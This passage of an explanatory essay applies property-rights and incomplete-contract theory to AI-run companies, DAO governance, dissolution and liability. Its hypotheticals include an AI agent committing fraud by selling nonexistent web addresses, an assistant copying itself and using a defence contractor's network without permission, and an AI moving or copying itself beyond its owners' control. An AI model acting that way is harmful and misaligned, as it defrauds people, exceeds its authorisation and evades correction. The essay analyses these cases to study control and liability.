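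Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales build on cases like this in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998). They argue that a firm can also give people power by regulating their access to a critical resource, even one that nobody can buy or sell. Suppose a firm lets one engineer work with its secret process. She owns nothing, but if she comes to understand the process better than anyone else, losing her will hurt the firm.

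Rajan and Zingales give two reasons why access can motivate people better than ownership. The engineer gains power only if she uses her access well, whereas an owner has some power even if he does nothing. Owners also have a reason not to specialise, because tailoring an asset to one partner can lower its value to everyone else. It may therefore be best for an outsider to own the asset while the people who work with it have only access. But access alone does not give the engineer residual control, because the firm still decides who else may learn the process, even if she can bargain hard over her pay.

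### Formal and real authority

A person can hold the right to decide but rarely use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. For instance, shareholders have limited control over their board, which may in turn defer to the chief executive.

They explain the gap by differences in information. In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one project from several that look alike at first, some of which would be disastrous. Each can work to find out what the projects would yield. If the superior finds out, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his favourite, and the superior accepts it because she might pick a disastrous project if she chose for herself.

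Suppose the superior has a 10 percent chance of becoming informed and the subordinate a 90 percent chance. She makes a real choice in 10 percent of cases. In 81 percent (90 percent of the remaining 90) she approves what he suggests, and in the last 9 percent neither knows enough and they do nothing. If her favourite project is worth $100,000 to her and his is worth $70,000 to her on average, she can expect

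0.10 × $100,000 + 0.81 × $70,000 = $66,700,

minus whatever she spends on finding out. She approves projects that she would have rejected if she had known more, and yet each approval was sensible given what she knew. This depends on their interests being reasonably close. If his favourites usually lost her money, she would do better to refuse them.

Subordinates gain real authority when their superior is overloaded or has to decide quickly. Aghion and Tirole mention outside examiners who do nothing until a finished thesis arrives, when they have little choice but to accept it. A superior may even welcome some loss of control, because the more often she overrules her subordinate, the less reason he has to investigate. She sometimes does better by giving him formal authority.

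In the model, the superior could always have reversed a decision if she had known enough to want to. Foss and Foss instead study owners who know what they want and still cannot get it. They criticise the property-rights theory for assuming that the law enforces ownership perfectly and at no cost. An employee who takes the company car on holiday has no right to it, but the company may never find out, or may not think it worth the trouble to object. Foss and Foss follow the economist Yoram Barzel, who defines a person's economic rights by what they can do with an asset, whatever the law entitles them to. Legal title is good evidence of residual control where courts and police are effective, but much poorer evidence elsewhere.

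### Could a better contract replace ownership?

The hold-up example assumes that Ben can predict how much he would receive from the courses, even though he cannot write a contract about them. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that people with this much foresight should not need ownership. If Ben and Ana can forecast what the possible outcomes would be worth to them, they can write a contract about those values and fill in the details of the courses later.

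They would then need a way to make each other tell the truth. Hart explains how this might work for the coal mine. Suppose the contract ties the mine manager's pay to her costs, which the power station can observe but a court cannot. She reports costs of 100 when they are really 60. The power station may challenge her by naming 60, and she must then pay a large fine to a third party. She is also offered the chance to supply coal at 80, halfway between the two figures. If she accepts, she shows that her report was false, since she would lose money at 80 if her costs were 100, and the power station receives the fine. If she refuses, the challenge fails and the power station also pays a fine. Neither side gains by lying, so the manager reports her true costs and can be rewarded for cutting them without owning the mine.

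Maskin (2002), in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, points out that the argument shows only that being unable to describe future events need not make people worse off, not that they can always do as well as they would with a complete contract. The result also rests on assumptions about people's preferences and information, and Maskin and Tirole give examples in which it fails without them. But the argument did expose a tension in the theory, which, as Tirole (1999) observes in *Incomplete Contracts*, treats people as fully rational and also as unable to write down what they expect. He thinks models with complete contracts might still explain authority and ownership.

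Defenders first replied by changing the assumptions. Ownership matters again if the parties can always renegotiate after the procedure has finished, cannot use a third party to collect fines, and do not mind risk. Hart helped prove this, but admits he is not very comfortable with such strong assumptions. He puts more weight on the fact that, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's article, he knew of nobody who had used a contract like theirs.

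Hart concludes that people are not fully rational. In later work, he and Moore assume that people treat a contract as a standard of fairness, and retaliate with poor work when the other side uses its discretion against them. Laboratory experiments broadly supported this. Buyers often chose a fixed price over a flexible one, and earned more with fixed prices because sellers retaliated more often under flexible contracts. Hart still claims only "partial success" for the whole programme, and says there is no widely agreed theory of incomplete contracts.

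Maskin and Tirole's criticism weakens the theory's explanation of why people need ownership much more than its account of what owners have. The contracts people actually sign have gaps, and when a gap becomes important, somebody has to decide what to do.

### Do shareholders own the corporation?

If owning an asset means having residual control over it, a corporation poses a problem, because the corporation itself owns the assets. Several scholars, including Jean-Philippe Robé, Paddy Ireland, David Ciepley and Simon Deakin, argue that shareholders own only their shares. They also argue that nobody can own the corporation, because it is a legal person.

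In *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, Langlois (2026) sets out this view to reject it. Its supporters can cite *Short v Treasury Commissioners*, an English case from the 1940s in which a judge said that shareholders are not "part owners of the company" in the eyes of the law. The economist John Kay checked Amazon's shareholders against a well-known list of eleven features of ownership and found that they fully satisfied two, partly satisfied three and failed six.

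Langlois replies that the English judge meant only that shareholders do not own slices of the company's property. A shareholder in a supermarket chain, for example, cannot take food home in place of a dividend. In a later case, Lord Millett described a company as both a person with its own rights and a thing that its shareholders own. Langlois thinks the eleven features leave out what matters most, which is who holds the rights that remain after contracts and laws have removed the rest. He thinks the shareholders hold them as a group. He accepts that managers have most of the day-to-day control, and thinks this is a good reason not to give them the formal rights as well.

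Much of this dispute is about the word "own". Both sides can agree that the corporation owns its factories and that shareholders elect the board. They disagree more seriously about whether these facts are enough to give shareholders final control. Langlois cites Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout, who see the board as an authority that does not take orders from any one group. Their view fits the rule that shareholders cannot tell a board what prices to charge. Hart conceded in 1989 that his theory did not distinguish between owners and managers, and that this made it "seriously inadequate" as a description of large public companies. The safest conclusion is that the board has residual control over the corporation's assets, and that shareholders have slower, less precise control over the board.

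Shareholder control is much tighter when a company has only one shareholder. Hart once advised the American government in a tax dispute with the bank Wells Fargo, which had moved some property leases into a separate subsidiary. He argued that the subsidiary was equivalent to a division of the bank, because the bank had total control of it, and the government won.

Nonprofit corporations have no owners, as Langlois notes, but their contracts also have gaps, and someone has to decide what to do in situations the contracts don't cover.

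### Whose decision would stand?

The theory suggests a way to identify who holds residual control in any arrangement, including one in which software makes the everyday decisions. The holder is the party whose decision would stand if something happened that no rule covered.

Suppose Ben manages Ana's holiday house under a contract that covers bookings, cleaning and repairs. A film company wants to rent the house for three months and paint it black. Ben wants to accept and Ana wants to refuse. If her refusal would stand, she has residual control of the house, even if Ben has made every decision about it for the past ten years. A burst pipe wouldn't test who has residual control, because the contract covers repairs and the outcome would show only who has that specific right. An offer they both wanted to accept wouldn't test it either, because they would have no disagreement to settle.

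The answer may be different in court and in practice. If Ben has the only keys and the film crew arrives while Ana is abroad, she may win her case after the house is already black. The answer may also change over time, for example if Ana stops paying her mortgage and the bank takes possession.

If a corporation with many shareholders owned the house, its board would decide about the film. Shareholders who objected could elect new directors, but probably not before the house was painted. If a charity owned it, there would be no shareholders, and the trustees' decision would stand unless a regulator or a court overturned it.

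## Who holds residual control when software runs the company?

Finding out who holds residual control of a company requires an event that no document covers and that people could disagree about. Losing its computers is a good test for a company run by software. Suppose Ana's LLC, which owns the rental house, runs its software on machines rented from a cloud host. On 1 March the host gives notice that it will end the contract on 31 March. The operating agreement directs the company to follow the program's output, but no document covers the loss of a host. The company could move the program to a more expensive host, switch to a different AI model, hire a human letting agent or sell the house.

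A careful lawyer could have added a clause about hosts. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, discusses an economic model in which even tiny costs of drafting clauses in advance make it best to leave gaps. AI could make such clauses very cheap by drafting them, even for cases that no human would think of. Rinehart still doubts that complete contracts will follow, because there may be limits to computing every contingency and because a court needs evidence that somebody broke a term. A clause about hosts would settle only this event, leaving other unforeseen events uncovered. Delaware's draft AIC law would partly cover this event by making the member run the business until it has a new AI agent, but an ordinary LLC has no such rule.

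### What the member can decide

Suppose the program selects a move to the more expensive host, but Ana would rather hire a letting agent. In Arrangement A, Ana's decision stands unless she has signed away her powers as the only member.

Ana's practical power may be much weaker than her legal right. If she has approved the program's choices for six years, she may not know which tenants are behind on rent or where the company keeps its records. She might accept the new host because she cannot judge the alternatives. The software would then have most of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, but Ana would keep residual control because she could still refuse.

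In Arrangement B, the repair company has the powers that Ana has in Arrangement A, but software exercises them. If one program on one host runs both companies, both lose their decision-maker on 31 March. A more careful founder would have used two programs on two hosts. The repair company's program could then hire the letting agent, and its decision would stand. But the house company is also the repair company's member, so its program could respond by changing who runs the repair company, and the structure doesn't determine which program would prevail.

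Arrangement C has no member. If Bayern is right that the company can continue, the program's output is still the company's decision throughout March. The program could sign with a new host on 20 March, for example. The company has money and can make contracts, so the new host has no reason to refuse, and nobody inside the company can object. If the program has not moved by 31 March, it stops producing output, and the operating agreement has nothing to adopt. The company still owns the house and owes its tenant repairs, but nobody can make decisions for it.

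### Developers, hosts and people with passwords

Legally, the host may end its contract, but it may not choose Ana's next tenant or sell her house. In practice, it can stop every decision the software makes, which matters most if the company cannot switch hosts quickly. A company with a month's notice and several hosts competing for its business has little to fear from any one of them, but if the program runs only on one host's specialised equipment, that host can demand a great deal to let it stay.

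A developer can have more influence than a host because it may be able to change what the software decides. An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. If the company rents access to a model, the developer keeps the weights and can update or withdraw the model, or change its terms of use. An update could change which host the program picks without anyone amending the operating agreement. If the company has its own copy of the weights, the developer can't change that copy, though a licence may restrict how the company uses it.

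*Going Headless?* (2026) applies the property-rights theory to specialised firms that rely on another company's AI to send them work. Their contracts cannot cover everything the other company might do, such as changing how it ranks them or launching a rival service. The paper recommends that they keep control of whatever would stay valuable if they switched to a different AI, including evidence, audit logs and procedures for professional approval. Ana's company could do the same with its leases, repair records and tenant histories. A new model could then take over in April, and the old developer would have less bargaining power.

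Banks and websites can also refuse to let an AI operate a customer's account. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, treat this power as a form of residual control. The platform decides whether software may act for the customer, even though it doesn't own her account or choose what she does with it. In their model, the customer, the AI's provider and the platform all invest before they bargain over the gains. If the platform can refuse any AI, the customer and the provider invest too little because they fear hold-up. If the customer has an unconditional right to use an AI, the provider spends too little on safety because other people bear some of the harm.

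Zhang and Xu favour a conditional rule, under which a platform would have to accept any AI that met set standards for security, record-keeping and the customer's authorisation, and could refuse any other. Their simulations support this rule but use assumed values rather than data from real platforms. The rule also requires that the customer be able to withdraw the AI's authority. This safeguard would provide very little protection in Arrangement C, because the customer is the company and only the AI makes the company's decisions.

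Passwords and signing keys can give someone power without any right to use it. A bank mandate, which tells a bank whose instructions to accept, may still name Ana after she leaves. If she also kept the password to the hosting account, she could move or delete the program. The company might have a good claim against her, but somebody would have to bring it. A program that alone holds its keys avoids this problem, although whoever controls its computers might be able to copy the keys.

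### Who controls a DAO

Voting power is concentrated in many DAOs, which are supposed to have no leader. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. In 39 of them, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power. Thirty-six DAOs required holders to register before voting, and on average only 21 percent of holders' tokens were registered.

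Some rules meant to protect DAOs made this concentration worse. To stop an attacker from buying tokens just before a vote, several DAOs give full voting power only to people who lock up their tokens, in some cases for four years. Many holders avoid the wait by using an intermediary, which locks up the tokens, passes on most of the income and keeps the votes. These holders give up residual control, probably without thinking of it that way. Pahari and colleagues found that a single intermediary held 53 percent of the votes in Curve, 57 percent in Angle and 65 percent in Balancer.

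Other studies also find that voting power is concentrated. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters who each had more than 5 percent of the votes on a proposal together held 76.2 percent of the voting power in decisions. Many DAOs also let token holders delegate their votes. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports that a single delegate controlled half of the delegated power in ENS, which runs a naming system for blockchain addresses. Reaching more than half took 13 delegates in the lending service Compound and 16 in the exchange Uniswap.

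*The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.998 for holdings of Uniswap's token. The coefficient is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 when one holder has nearly everything. This figure probably overstates the inequality among people, because a trading platform's wallet may hold tokens for thousands of customers. But those customers often cannot vote with their tokens, so the figure may be a fair guide to control. The paper also distinguishes an application from the blockchain it runs on. Uniswap's largest holders cannot freeze anyone's balance on the blockchain, but a small group can vote to change the application's settings.

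Votes matter less in an emergency, when there may be no time to hold one. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examines 52 interventions in blockchain systems, usually in response to a theft. A fixed group with special keys acted in 38 cases, and a council with delegated powers acted in nine. Only five went through a vote or a similar community process. Key-holders typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes and councils in 60 to 90, while votes took days.

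These thefts are close to a direct test of residual control, because most of them exploited something the software's developers had not foreseen. The outcome of a November 2025 theft from the exchange Balancer depended on who could still intervene. Balancer's developers could pause each pool of money only for a limited period after its launch. They stopped the losses in newer pools, but the theft succeeded in older ones because the period had expired and nobody could pause them. At StakeWise, which was also affected, a group of seven key-holders recovered $20.7 million by cancelling stolen tokens in the thief's wallet and issuing replacements. StakeWise then began a vote on giving up that power.

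Elem and Talmon's sample contains only interventions, so it cannot show how often nobody was able to intervene. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common administrators' keys are. Among the 500 smart contracts holding the most ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, those whose records showed signs of an administrator's key held about 2.5 million ether. That total may include ether in contracts whose administrators have since given up their keys, or whose "administrator" is a vote of token holders.

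None of these studies concerns a company that an AI runs alone, but they show that removing the official leader often leaves control with whoever has the votes or the keys. Anyone who claims that a memberless LLC is beyond human control should therefore have to show who holds its passwords.

### The state's power to dissolve a company

If the company in Arrangement C is doing harm, the state can try to end it. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that this power is already an off-switch for AI systems that act through companies. A state creates a company and may dissolve it at its discretion, whereas humans are born with rights that no state may revoke. They therefore see no conflict between giving an AI-run company legal personality and having the power to shut it down.

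Their paper is mainly about the different possibility that some future AI might deserve to be a person in its own right. They distinguish an off-switch, which suspends such an AI and saves its weights and current state, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. They argue that American law would permit a mandatory off-switch even if the AI had a right to go on existing, much as it permits quarantine. Dissolving a company, which they call the corporate equivalent of a kill-switch, needs no such justification.

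They are right that a company has no fundamental right to exist, but the practical conclusion is less certain. A legislature can repeal the LLC statute, but to dissolve a particular company, a judge or official normally needs both grounds and a request from someone entitled to make one. Dissolution also ends the company's ordinary business without shutting down the software. If Delaware dissolved Ana's company on 20 March, the program could keep answering tenants' emails until somebody stopped it or the host closed the account on 31 March.

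The state's power is also poorly suited to filling gaps. A court could appoint somebody to wind up the company, and that person's decision about the house would stand. But no court chooses a new host just because the old one has given notice. The state can ultimately decide whether a company exists while somebody or something else decides nearly everything the company does.

### A manager that somebody can own

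In the property-rights theory, people can own a mine but not the skill of whoever runs it. *Endogenous Firm Ownership in General Equilibrium* (Gans, 2025) builds on this difference to model a whole economy, with markets for labour and firm ownership. In the model, managers create firms and then sell them to outside investors.

Suppose a firm needs an asset, a worker and a manager, and together they earn $90,000 more than they could separately. If an outside investor owns the asset, all three people must agree, and each can expect $30,000. If the manager owns it, only the manager and the worker must agree, and each can expect $45,000. Owning the asset is therefore worth $15,000 to the manager, who would be paid either way, and $30,000 to the investor, who would otherwise get nothing. The investor can outbid the manager, and the manager can profit from both selling the asset and doing the job.

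An AI manager changes this bargain because its skill can be owned. If the company has its own copy of the AI, nobody needs to pay the AI to keep working, so the investor and the worker can share the whole $90,000. If the company rents the AI from a developer, the developer can bargain for the manager's $30,000 when no other model would do, but can expect little more than the cost of running the model when a dozen others would do equally well.

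In one of the numerical examples in *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), coders earn about six times what they could get outside the firm because there are only six of them. Firms can run as many copies of an AI as they like by paying for the computing, so its skill earns no such premium. An AI that somebody else can copy can't demand better terms by threatening to leave, as Hart's mine expert can, so its bargaining power passes to whoever controls the weights or the computers.

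A person can own an AI without knowing what it will do. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare training an AI to writing an incomplete contract. Developers reward a model for some kinds of behaviour, but they cannot specify a reward for every situation, so they cannot be sure what the model is pursuing. When the host gives notice, the program's response may come from training that nobody designed with hosts in mind, in which case the developer would have influenced the decision without making it.

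Arrangement C adds a harder problem. The company owns the AI, so under the theory it has residual control over the AI. But the AI makes the company's decisions, including decisions about itself. The theory can't resolve this circularity because it assumes that ownership eventually leads to a person.

### Whether AI moves control to the centre

The same theory can predict where control should lie when AI becomes very capable. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) consider a headquarters and two local managers, such as those of a café chain. Headquarters can coordinate the cafés if it owns them, but a manager who owns her café has more reason to improve it, just as Ben had more reason to invest when he owned the holiday house.

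Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α the share of that value she could obtain alone. Ownership by headquarters is then better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could obtain 20 percent alone, it is enough for coordination to raise the value by more than 60 percent.

This result holds only if headquarters can do without the manager's local knowledge. If she alone knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and she cannot pass this on, the café is useless to headquarters without her, so she should own it. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central planning in 1945. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument by turning such knowledge into data that headquarters can store and copy.

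AI also increases how much headquarters can handle. If there are N cafés and headquarters can pay attention to only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α still at 20 percent, coordination must multiply value by about 2.5 if headquarters can follow five of the cafés, but by only about 1.24 if it can follow all ten.

The supporting evidence mostly predates modern AI. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. These cases show that computers can move decisions from a branch to its head office, but not that software can take control from the company's owners.

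If the model is right, control of companies like Ana's could be more concentrated than a public register would show. A firm that operated the software for a thousand rental LLCs might learn more about the houses than any LLC's member knew. Each LLC would have its own member and operating agreement, but the software firm might pick a new host for all of them on 1 March.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give a reason to leave some control with AI systems at the edge of an organisation. Contracts between machines are incomplete too, so an AI may need residual rights of control to deal with unforeseen events. A rover on Mars, for example, cannot wait for instructions when a signal takes minutes to arrive, but its engineers can still reprogram it the next day. An AI can therefore have the right to act first without having the power to make decisions that nobody can reverse.

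### When nobody knows who owns the AI

If the program left the company's server and copied itself elsewhere, its new host might not know where it came from. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) proposes handling such cases with old rules of property law. Where people can trace an AI to its creator, Fagan would use accession, the rule that gives a calf to the owner of the cow. In his example, Parent, Inc. tells its AI to make a profit, and the AI sets up its own company to exploit Parent's inventions. Fagan would give the new company to Parent, because businesses would invest less in AI if they could lose what it produced.

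If nobody can trace the AI, Fagan would assign ownership based on where it runs. He would normally give an AI on a private server used by only one firm to that firm, which can switch off the machine. An AI on a cloud service such as Amazon's would go to the first person to gain decrypted access. Amazon would have no better claim than anyone else, because it did nothing to attract the AI and has no special incentive to improve it. Fagan would offer bounties for harmful systems and for those not worth the cost of capturing. He sees no benefit in making the government the default owner, because the government would not control the AI until it captured it, and declaring government ownership would discourage others from trying.

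The proposal would at least put an identifiable person in charge of a stray AI. But it rewards whoever breaks in first, and it might be hard to tell a thief from a rescuer. Fagan acknowledges that laws against hacking would have to change. A stranger could also claim software from a business that had merely kept poor ownership records.

Arrangement C fits neither rule well. The AI is traceable because the company owns it. Accession would therefore give any new AI it created to the company, which the original AI runs. Fagan avoids this circularity by assuming that the law requires humans at the top of every chain of ownership, which Bayern disputes. First possession might matter if a court decided that the company had ended and nobody claimed its property.

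### Who controls a company that owns its AI

There is a fairly strong case that the AI has residual control in Arrangement C while it is running. It can respond to the host's notice, the company will carry out its response, and no member can overrule it. It depends on other people for computers and electricity, but so does every human manager. Suppliers who can cut these off do not run the company, just as a landlord who can evict a shop does not run the shop. If the AI has its own copy of the weights, exclusive use of the company's keys and enough money to move to another host, no single supplier controls it.

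The developer, the host or the state could be said to hold residual control because each may be able to stop the AI, and the AI may have no way to resist. This argument is strongest for the developer when the company rents a model it cannot replace, because the developer can then change the company's decisions as well as end them. It is weaker for a host, which can switch off the software but gains no right to the company's property. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) give this view some support, since they were meant to run themselves, but people with keys often turned out to have the final say.

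*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, with consequences if they fail to do so. It argues that organisations give this ability away "one delegation at a time" until nobody can refuse. On that definition nobody controls the company in Arrangement C, but the definition rules out control by software from the start because it requires a person. The host's notice is better evidence that nobody has control. If the program cannot respond to it, the company makes no decision on 1 April, much as nobody could pause Balancer's older pools.

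Which view is right depends mainly on the software. A simple escrow program would not respond to the notice, so control would pass to anyone who had the keys and chose to act, or to nobody. A capable AI that could move itself would have residual control in practice, though not as a legal right of its own, until someone stopped it. If it ran on a rented model, the model's developer would probably have more control than the AI.

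The table applies this reasoning to the host's notice. It assumes that Ana has not signed away her powers in Arrangement A and that Bayern's reading of the law is correct for Arrangements B and C.

| Possible holder | A: Ana is the member | B: two companies own each other | C: no member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Ana has the legal right to decide, and can use it if she has access to the accounts | Each company has the right over the other, but software exercises it | Nobody |
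| Developer | No right over the house; can change or withdraw a rented model, but Ana can replace it | The same power, over both companies if they use the same model | The same power, with no member to replace the model |
| Host | May end its contract; Ana can find another | May stop both companies if they share a host | May stop all decisions if the AI has not moved in time |
| Holder of passwords or keys | Can act first, but Ana can object and sue | Can act, and only software can object for the companies | Can act, and nobody may object once the AI is off |
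| Courts and the state | Can dissolve the company on legal grounds | Can dissolve either company, which leaves the other without a member | Can dissolve the company, and a court can put someone in charge of winding it up |
| The AI | No legal right; may have real authority if Ana always agrees | No legal right of its own; its output decides for both companies | No legal right of its own; its output is the company's decision while it runs |
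| Whose decision stands? | Ana's | The software's, unless both programs stop or they disagree | The AI's if it can respond in time; otherwise a key-holder's in practice, or nobody's |

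## Who pays and who is punished when an AI-run company does harm?

The person who makes a company's final decisions often does not pay for the harm those decisions cause. Limited liability can protect even an owner who makes every decision. When software decides, many people may have influenced the outcome without any of them choosing the harm, and the victim may bear the loss.

Suppose that before leaving her escrow company, Ana replaced its simple program with a general-purpose AI model and instructed it to increase the company's income. A year later, the AI agent advertises fifty website addresses that nobody has offered for sale. Fifty buyers each pay $2,000. The agent spends most of the $100,000 on computing, and the company has $20,000 left when one buyer, Maya, realises that her address will never arrive.

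### Whom Maya can sue

Maya's easiest claim is against the company for breach of contract. It promised to deliver the address or refund her and did neither, and she doesn't have to prove what anyone knew. A fraud claim is harder. She would have to prove that the company made a false statement about something important, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was, and meant her to rely on it. She would also have to prove that she reasonably relied on it and lost money. A fraud claim may still be worth bringing, because it can lead to punitive damages and help her hold the people behind the company liable.

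If the company never answers the lawsuit, Maya wins by default, but she still has to collect the money. A court can order a bank to hand over the company's balance. If the company holds cryptocurrency and only the AI has the keys, the court has nobody inside the company to threaten with contempt. If all fifty buyers claim, $20,000 covers a fifth of their losses, or $400 each before legal costs.

If Ana had stayed as the company's member, Maya could hold her liable by proving that Ana took part in the fraud, or by persuading the court to pierce the veil because Ana had left the company with too little money. If the company had paid the $100,000 to Ana, Maya could also use the law on voidable transfers, which lets creditors recover property that an insolvent debtor has given away. That law would probably not let her recover payments to a cloud host that supplied computing at a fair price and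 knew nothing about the fraud.

Chinese law puts more of the burden on the owner. A company's sole shareholder must prove that the company's assets are separate from their own, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026). But a rule about members doesn't help Maya when the company has no members. If two companies own each other, she could try to recover from the second, but it may own as little as the first.

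Ana can still be liable for what she did before she left. Maya would have to prove that Ana built the agent to cheat, or released it carelessly when she should have expected something like this. The instruction to increase income is some evidence of carelessness, but many honest businesses might give an AI agent the same instruction. Maya's loss is also purely financial, and American courts often refuse to award damages for carelessness that costs a stranger money without injuring anyone or damaging property.

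The same rule would obstruct a claim against the AI's developer. Maya would also need to show that the model was defective or that the developer had trained it carelessly, and that this caused her loss. The developer could blame Ana's instruction. Liu proposes that courts ask whether the developer supplied a product, a service or a mixture of the two, and then consider where the defect came from and who had control.

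The deployer, meaning whoever put the agent to work, would normally be a better party to sue. If a software firm ran escrow services for a thousand companies like Ana's, Maya could sue that firm. Under a rule called respondeat superior, employers must usually pay for the wrongs their employees commit at work, and some scholars would extend the rule to AI agents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the rule applies only when the employee has committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as fraud. An AI agent with no legal duties cannot commit a tort. Maya could avoid this problem by arguing that the agent's advertisements were the deployer's own statements, since the law regards software as its user's instrument. But once Ana has left, the only deployer is the company that Maya has already sued.

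### Blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from asserting as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused" the harm.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)*, found no example of the defence succeeding, but described an attempt in Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

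AB 316 removes a defense but does not make anyone liable. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted text addresses this objection by allowing defendants to present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and the fault of "any other person or entity".

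Air Canada's chatbot was not a separate legal entity, but an AI-run LLC would be. An airline that bought its customer service from such an LLC could argue that the LLC was at fault, and AB 316 does not forbid that argument. A court might still hold the airline to whatever appeared on its own website. In Maya's case, AB 316 would stop Ana and the developer from blaming the AI, but Maya would still have to prove her case against either of them.

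### Proving what a company knew

Courts normally attribute the state of mind of a company's people to the company. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates its employees had arranged, and treated their knowledge and purposes as the railroad's own. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees of the Bank of New England had known. Prosecutors often prove a company's state of mind through an employee who cooperates in return for a lighter sentence.

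If no employee knew anything, a court could ask what the human most closely connected to the AI's actions knew. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 appeal in Singapore about cryptocurrency trades at absurd prices, the majority asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the trading software. That test made sense for a program that always produced the same output from the same input. It would work badly for Ana, because she wrote no rule about fake sellers and may never have imagined them.

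A court could instead infer a purpose from the agent's conduct. Suppose the agent's records show that it searched for sellers, found none and advertised the addresses anyway. A jury would readily find fraud if a human clerk had left those records. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a legal fiction for tracing culpability through AI systems without making them legal persons. An agent's records could be better evidence than a human's memory, but a model's written explanation of a decision may not describe what produced it.

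Legislatures could also relieve the victim of the burden of proof. Delaware's draft AIC bill would do this by presuming what an AI agent knew and intended. Alternatively, legislatures could ignore state of mind and make a company pay for any false statement that costs a customer money. That would be the simplest way to compensate Maya, but a poor basis for punishment, because it would treat a company whose agent misread a register the same as one whose agent invented fifty sellers.

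### Why a company with no money is hard to deter

Even if Maya and the prosecutors could prove everything, the threat of punishment might not have prevented the fraud. The scheme earns $100,000. Suppose the fine is $150,000 and the authorities have an 80 percent chance of catching the company. A company that can pay the fine should expect to lose

0.80 × $150,000 = $120,000.

This is more than the scheme earns, so a company that cares about money would not attempt it. But if the company has paid out the gains and has only $20,000 left, it should expect to lose

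0.80 × $20,000 = $16,000.

The scheme is now worthwhile, and raising the fine to $1 million would change nothing.

With an 80 percent chance of a penalty, the authorities must be able to collect more than $125,000 to make the scheme unprofitable on average, because 80 percent of $125,000 is the $100,000 the scheme earns. If the law could keep that $100,000 in the company until the case ended, a little more than $25,000 of other money would be enough. If the company can pay out the gains first, it needs more than $125,000 that it cannot pay out. A minimum capital rule is therefore much less effective without a rule limiting withdrawals.

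Ordinary companies can also be short of money, but their human managers risk prison. Suppose a manager would earn a $30,000 bonus from the scheme and would pay $200,000 to avoid a prison sentence. Even a 25 percent chance of conviction would be as bad for her as losing $50,000, so she would refuse to take part. Paying out the company's money would not reduce that risk.

Prison is a much weaker threat to a manager who approves whatever the software proposes without understanding it. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that she knew about any fraud, which gives her a reason not to examine the proposals. A rule that punished managers for failing to supervise the software would help, but not in a company without a human manager.

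*Operational Agency* describes the worry that an AI cannot go to jail and may have no assets beyond what its creators gave it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that making AI systems legal persons could therefore let humans hide behind "synthetic fronts" and add to the problems of limited liability. An LLC with little money and no members could have much the same effect even if AI systems are not made legal persons.

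### Companies that humans own and AIs run

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion in *How to Count AIs*. They think the law could influence an AI by giving it a company with money to lose. They call this company, which humans would own and AIs would run, an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp.

The A-corp is meant to solve two problems of identity. The first, called thin identity, is connecting an AI's actions to a human. In one example, a man asks an AI assistant to speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and recruits some small open-source models to examine nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the AI agent that authorised the connection.

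The second problem, thick identity, is telling one AI agent from another. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to punish AI agents as well as humans, because a human often can't foresee or prevent what an agent does. They are replying to scholars such as Jack Balkin, who have argued that the law only needs to divide rights and duties among humans. If a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, for example, punishing only Walmart would leave out the person who could most easily have prevented it. They stress that an AI agent only has to act as if it had goals for the law to punish it, whether or not it is conscious.

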